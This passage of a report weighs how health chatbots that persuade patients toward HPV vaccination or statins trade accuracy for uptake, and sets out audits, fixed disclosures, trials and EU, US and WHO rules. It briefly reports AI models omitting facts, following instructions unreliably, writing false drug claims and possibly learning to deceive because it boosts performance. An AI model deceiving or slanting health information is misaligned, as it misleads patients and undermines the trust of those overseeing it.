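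The purpose also matters. A smoker might welcome a chatbot that detects signs of stress from a smartwatch and offers help with a craving. It would be manipulative to use the same signal to find when a hesitant parent is least likely to argue, and the parent would probably object if they found out.

### What each position requires of a chatbot's accuracy

These positions lead to different standards of accuracy.

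| Position | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Informing without steering | True claims, correct sizes, everything the user would consider relevant, and no slant |
| Rational persuasion | True reasons and enough information to understand the decision, with an open recommendation |
| Persuasion to protect others | The same, plus good evidence that the behavior protects others |
| Persuasion for the patient's own good | True claims, but framing and emphasis may favor the healthier choice |
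| Judging by health outcomes alone | As much accuracy as produces the best outcomes |

Blumenthal-Barby describes the usual view that giving reasons is unproblematic as long as the speaker believes them. It isn't clear that an LLM believes anything, so the deployer must instead have good grounds for thinking the chatbot's claims are true. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* warns that it isn't clear whether a model told to "actively persuade" would present facts selectively. A deployer who adds such an instruction without checking the replies doesn't have those grounds.

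Only the last position in the table openly allows a deployer to accept lower accuracy to save lives. In the invented HPV example, a persuasive prompt raises uptake by 4 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 6. If 10,000 parents each hear ten claims, the prompt leads to 400 more vaccinations and 6,000 more inaccurate claims, or 15 for each extra vaccination.

#### The argument for accepting some errors

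Many of those errors might be trivial, such as the wrong year for the vaccine's approval. If the extra vaccinations prevent even one death from cancer, it seems perverse to reject the prompt over a few thousand wrong dates. Doctors and leaflets are sometimes wrong too, and turning off the chatbot could leave parents with worse sources.

Some ethicists who value autonomy also allow exceptions. Blumenthal-Barby discusses a patient who will lose the ability to make medical decisions if they don't take a psychiatric drug. A doctor might be justified in slanting the description of the drug's risks to protect the patient's future autonomy. Someone could make a similar argument for a small exaggeration that would save many lives in a deadly outbreak.

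#### The argument against

Saving lives justifies errors only if an accurate chatbot couldn't save as many. The experiments so far give little reason to think that errors are necessary. An instruction to be accurate didn't clearly weaken GPT-4o's case against conspiracy theories, and looking up facts didn't seem to make PersuaBot less persuasive. A deployer should therefore try to remove the errors without losing the extra vaccinations before claiming that the vaccinations depend on the errors.

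The calculation also has to include lost trust. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the public learns of the slant, and that if it does, uptake of an equally valuable vaccine falls by 8 points among the same number of families. The expected loss is 0.5 × 8 = 4 points, which cancels the original gain. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The deployer has to guess them, and because it wants the campaign to succeed, it may well guess too low.

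Critics whose main concern is consent would object even if the calculation showed a net benefit. Oxman and colleagues say that hiding a well-documented, serious side effect is manipulative even when the benefits far outweigh the harms. The 10,000 parents in the example are entitled to decide for their own children, and most of them would hear false information that didn't change their decision.

This objection applies less to trivial errors. A wrong approval date doesn't affect what the parent understands about the choice, but a missing side effect or an exaggerated benefit does. A small loss of accuracy is easiest to defend when the errors are irrelevant to the decision, the deployer corrects them as it finds them, and no equally effective version of the chatbot makes fewer errors.

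A deadly outbreak remains the hardest case, because an exaggeration might save lives that the truth wouldn't. But a government can still issue an urgent warning, bring vaccines to people's homes or require vaccination by law, and in each case people can see what it is doing and object.

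## What deployers can do and what the law requires

Few laws apply to a chatbot that misleads people with true statements, so deployers mostly have to prevent this themselves. They can do much of this work before launch, starting with how they define success.

### The goal

A health department that judges its HPV chatbot only by bookings will tend to pick the version that produces the most. In the Chinese school trial, Hou and colleagues found that 9.6% of parents who used the chatbot's "nurse" role had a daughter vaccinated or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the "expert". Parents chose the role themselves, so those already close to booking may have preferred the nurse. Such a department would probably still make the nurse the default, even though only the expert gave references that parents could check.

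Training a model to increase bookings carries more risk. In the UK political experiments, showing users only the draft most likely to persuade them made the Llama models slightly less accurate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that AI systems may learn to deceive because deception improves their performance, even if nobody intended it.

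Understanding is a better goal. After the conversation, the department could ask parents what the vaccine prevents and which side effects are common. A month later, it could ask whether they would make the same decision again. A parent who understands the facts and still refuses the vaccine would count as a success for the chatbot, though not for the vaccination campaign.

Both measures have weaknesses. A model trained on quiz scores may teach parents only what the quiz covers, and parents who never learn that the chatbot misled them will probably stand by their decision. No published experiment seems to have compared a health chatbot trained for understanding with one trained for uptake, so nobody knows how many vaccinations might be lost by choosing understanding. The department should also check its contract, because a vendor that earns a fee per booking has a reason to favor bookings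 whatever the official goal is.

### Vetted sources and accurate claims

Retrieval from a vetted library gives the model reliable facts. Hou and colleagues' library also included common rumors and their corrections, so the chatbot could look up a rebuttal instead of writing one.

Retrieval can't supply a fact that is missing from the library. If none of the documents mentions fainting, the chatbot may not mention it either. A library also goes out of date. Around the time of the trial, a growing number of Chinese regions were making the HPV vaccine free, so an answer about its price could soon have become wrong. Each document needs a review date and a person responsible for updating it.

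The deployer can also tell the model to be accurate. In the conspiracy theory experiments, first reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" reduced GPT-4o's errors without clearly making its arguments against the theories less persuasive. Every persuasive health chatbot should have a similar instruction, since adding one takes almost no effort.

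But neither retrieval nor this instruction makes the model mention inconvenient facts, and Costello and colleagues point out that fact-checkers can't flag a misleading claim that is technically accurate. A department could add, "Before you recommend the vaccine, mention its common side effects." But models don't always follow instructions, so the deployer shouldn't rely on the model to mention the most important facts.

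### Content that every user should see

Ordinary software can insert approved text at fixed points in a conversation, so the model can't omit or soften it. A clinic's statin chatbot might use the text below (the clinic and the heart attack figures are invented).

| Content | Approved text | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and purpose | "I'm an AI program run by Northside Clinic. The clinic wants more patients to take the statins their doctors prescribe." | At the start |
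| Benefit in absolute numbers | "Of 100 men with your risk, about 8 would have a heart attack within ten years without a statin, and about 6 with one." | Before any recommendation |
| Common side effects | "Some people get muscle pain. In one trial, people who had quit statins had nearly as many symptoms on placebo tablets." | Before any recommendation |
| Uncertainty | "These are averages. Nobody can tell whether you would be one of the people it helps." | With the numbers |
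| Warning signs | "Call us the same day if you have severe muscle pain or dark urine." | Before the conversation ends |

The benefit figures must match the patient, so a chatbot that doesn't have his age, blood pressure and cholesterol should leave calculating the benefit to his doctor. It could ask how much detail he wants about minor side effects, but it should always give the warning signs.

Telling people a chatbot's purpose gives them a reason to ask what it has left out, but it can't make up for a slanted answer. People who learned that a chatbot was reading their body signals didn't clearly become harder to persuade.

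### Handing over to a clinician

The chatbot should offer to connect the user with a clinician when the answer depends on the user's medical history, when the user describes a possibly serious symptom, or whenever the user asks for one. It should also send the clinician the conversation so that they can correct any mistakes in it.

Deployers need enough staff to handle handovers from the chatbot. In the Chinese trial, about 408 more parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional than would have done so at the usual care group's rate, and there were about 16 extra doses. A similar program would therefore need staff time for roughly 25 consultations per extra dose, although some of those families might vaccinate later.

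If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, they may see no reason to ask for a human. Fixed rules can catch some of these cases. For example, the software could offer a call with a nurse whenever a patient taking statins types "dark urine", whatever the model replies.

### A trial against the leaflet or reminder

Before launch, the deployer should test the chatbot against the leaflets or reminders it already sends. Government leaflets raised parents' intentions about as much as chatbots did, and plain reminders worked as well as a chatbot for late refills. If a chatbot works no better than a leaflet, it has no added benefit to justify the extra risk of errors.

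Suppose 10% of children get the HPV vaccine within three months when their parents receive a leaflet, and the department hopes the chatbot will raise that to 12%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 3,800 families per group. A large county could randomly choose which families get a link to the chatbot and which get the leaflet, send both on the same day, and count doses in its vaccination registry. A small clinic would have to join with others or rely on a larger trial of the same chatbot.

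If uptake is the same, the chatbot might still help people whom the leaflet doesn't reach, such as parents who read a language it doesn't cover. The department should then test the chatbot with those parents and check whether a translated leaflet would do as well.

### A monthly audit

A chatbot that was accurate at launch may not stay accurate, because users ask new questions and vendors change their models. Suppose the department accepts a 2% error rate and wants to know if it reaches 5%.

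If 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But finding one error proves little, because a chatbot with an error rate of only 1% would also produce at least one in about 45% of such samples. To distinguish 5% from 2%, the department needs this many claims:

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is 0.02 and *p*₁ is 0.05. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of months, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of noticing an error rate of 5%. The required sample is about 290 claims.

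The required sample rises to about 400 claims if errors cluster in certain conversations, assuming reviewers check five claims per conversation and the correlation between errors in the same conversation is 0.1. Checking 500 claims, five from each of 100 random conversations, would leave some margin. At three minutes per claim, this would take 25 hours a month.

With this sample, the department could set its alarm at 17 errors a month. A chatbot with a 2% error rate would average 10 errors and set off the alarm in about one month in 20. One with a 5% error rate would average 25 and set it off in more than nine months in ten.

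#### Omissions

Reviewers should also read the 100 conversations in full and score omissions separately, using a list of facts users should hear and a rule for when each is relevant. For the HPV chatbot, fainting is relevant whenever a parent asks about side effects. If parents ask about safety or side effects as often as they did in the Chinese trial, fainting would be relevant in about 90 of the 100 conversations.

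Suppose the department expects the chatbot to mention fainting in 90% of those conversations. A monthly alarm set at 15 or more omissions would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If the share fell to 80%, the alarm would go off in about four months in five.

#### Checking the checker

An LLM checker can review every conversation, but people have to measure how often the checker is wrong. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims and 300 of them (3%) are inaccurate. A checker that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would flag 270 errors and 485 correct claims. The estimated error rate would be about 7.6%, more than twice the real rate.

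If the department knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the estimate:

error rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

In the example, (0.0755 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03.

To measure those rates, human reviewers should rate a random sample of claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The sample has to include claims that the checker passed, or nobody would find the 30 errors it missed. At an error rate of 3%, the 500 monthly claims would contain only about 15 errors, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The department could combine several months of claims or test the checker on claims already known to be false. It should also have two people rate each claim, since even professional fact-checkers often disagree.

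#### When to withdraw the chatbot

One bad month can be due to chance, so after an accuracy alarm the department could immediately check another 500 claims and withdraw the chatbot if it again finds 17 or more errors. A chatbot with a 2% error rate would fail both checks in about one month in 400, while one with a 5% rate would fail both in more than four months in five.

The department should suspend the chatbot after one dangerous error, such as telling a man with severe muscle pain and dark urine to keep taking his statin, whatever the overall error rate. It should write down these limits before launch, because it may be tempted to explain away a bad result once the chatbot is popular. It also needs a replacement ready, such as the old leaflet.

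#### After every update

Before switching to a new version of the model, the department should repeat the full audit with saved questions and simulated users. This applies even if the model keeps its name, because the two versions of GPT-4o in the UK political experiments differed widely in accuracy. The department should also repeat the audit when it changes the prompt or the library.

Waiting for the next monthly check would let many errors through. If a chatbot has 2,000 conversations a month with ten claims each, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 7% adds 1,000 errors in that month. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the model version fixed and give notice before changing it.

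### European Union rules

#### The ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Under the Commission's guidelines, using such a technique breaks the law only if it also substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

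A true but one-sided message can meet some of these conditions. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options and the risks and benefits of each, and accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. But a girl who gets the HPV vaccine after her parent hears only about its benefits is unlikely to suffer significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply if a patient with severe muscle damage stays on a statin because a chatbot keeps stressing that muscle pain on statins is usually a nocebo effect.

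The ban also allows ordinary persuasion and medical treatment. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, says it shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as getting the patient's explicit consent.

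Under the guidelines, accidental errors usually don't count as deception if the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. But this exception applies mainly to systems that are neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas, which include health. A health department therefore can't safely assume that a general warning about mistakes would protect it.

#### The duty to disclose that users are talking to an AI

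Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required providers to ensure that their chatbots tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list health care chatbots as covered but exclude simple rule-based replies. A health department can count as a provider if it builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name.

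One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions isn't, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". For health advice, the guidelines say periodic reminders are likely to be necessary. They also warn that people can get used to notices and stop seeing them.

This duty covers only the chatbot's artificial nature, so it doesn't apply to one-sided messages. A chatbot could comply by opening with "You are talking to an AI system" without ever revealing that it was instructed to get the child vaccinated. AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making a booking, must also disclose whom they are acting for. That would reveal the sponsor, but not necessarily the goal.

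The Act also requires deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating. This could apply to a chatbot that infers a smoker's stress from smartwatch data.

EU consumer law is more relevant to the problem because it prohibits businesses from misleading consumers by leaving out important information about a product or service. It could apply to a private clinic that sells a treatment through a one-sided chatbot, but it is less likely to apply to a health department that offers a free vaccine.

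#### Changed dates

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which could include some medical chatbots. The delay doesn't affect the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

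### United States rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and whether software counts depends largely on its intended use. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on general wellness exempts low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle from its device requirements. Its guidance on decision-support software from the same month explains an exemption for some tools that advise health professionals. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

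A chatbot that gives general information about the HPV vaccine probably isn't a medical device, while one that tells a patient whether to stop a blood thinner may well be one. Under a separate policy, the FDA generally doesn't enforce device rules against software that offers motivational guidance to smokers trying to quit.

None of these documents sets a test for whether a chatbot's message is balanced. Other FDA rules require prescription drug advertisements to present benefits and risks fairly, so a one-sided chatbot would be a bigger legal risk for a statin's manufacturer than for a clinic.

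California has two relevant laws. AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. These providers must tell patients that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Messages about appointments and other administrative matters are exempt.

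AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from implying that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. A chatbot that called itself a "nurse", as in one role in the Chinese trial, could break this law. Neither law requires a balanced message, so a chatbot could make every required disclosure without mentioning fainting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader power over misleading content. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, which the FTC defines to include omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something relevant to their decision. A company that promotes a supplement through a chatbot could therefore break the law even if everything the chatbot says is true. But the FTC's authority generally doesn't cover state health departments or most charities, which run many vaccination campaigns.

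### World Health Organization guidance

In 2024 guidance, the World Health Organization warned that large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and other data, can produce false, inaccurate, biased or incomplete statements about health. The warning covers one-sided messages because they are incomplete, but the guidance isn't legally binding.

The WHO also recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release, with published results. These audits would go further than a department's own monthly audit because an outside auditor has less reason to overlook problems in a popular program.

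### AI companies' policies

The main AI companies restrict misleading health content, but their policies don't generally forbid persuading people to accept a recommended treatment.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses one-sided messages most directly. It says Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. But it allows Claude to write a persuasive essay on request, because Claude and the user both understand that the essay isn't Claude's own view. A parent talking to a vaccine chatbot doesn't have that understanding unless the chatbot discloses its purpose.

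Anthropic's 2025 usage policy also requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches consumers, although general wellness advice is exempt. That review would be hard to provide for a chatbot that answers parents instantly.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit tailored medical advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, it is a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would change a user's understanding. Google's generative AI policy prohibits misleading claims about harmful health practices when the purpose is to deceive, so it would rarely cover a one-sided case for a recommended vaccine.

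Written policies don't guarantee that models will follow them. GPT-4o, for example, readily wrote letters with false claims about brand-name drugs. A deployer can also download an open model and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations and is unlikely to notice a breach.
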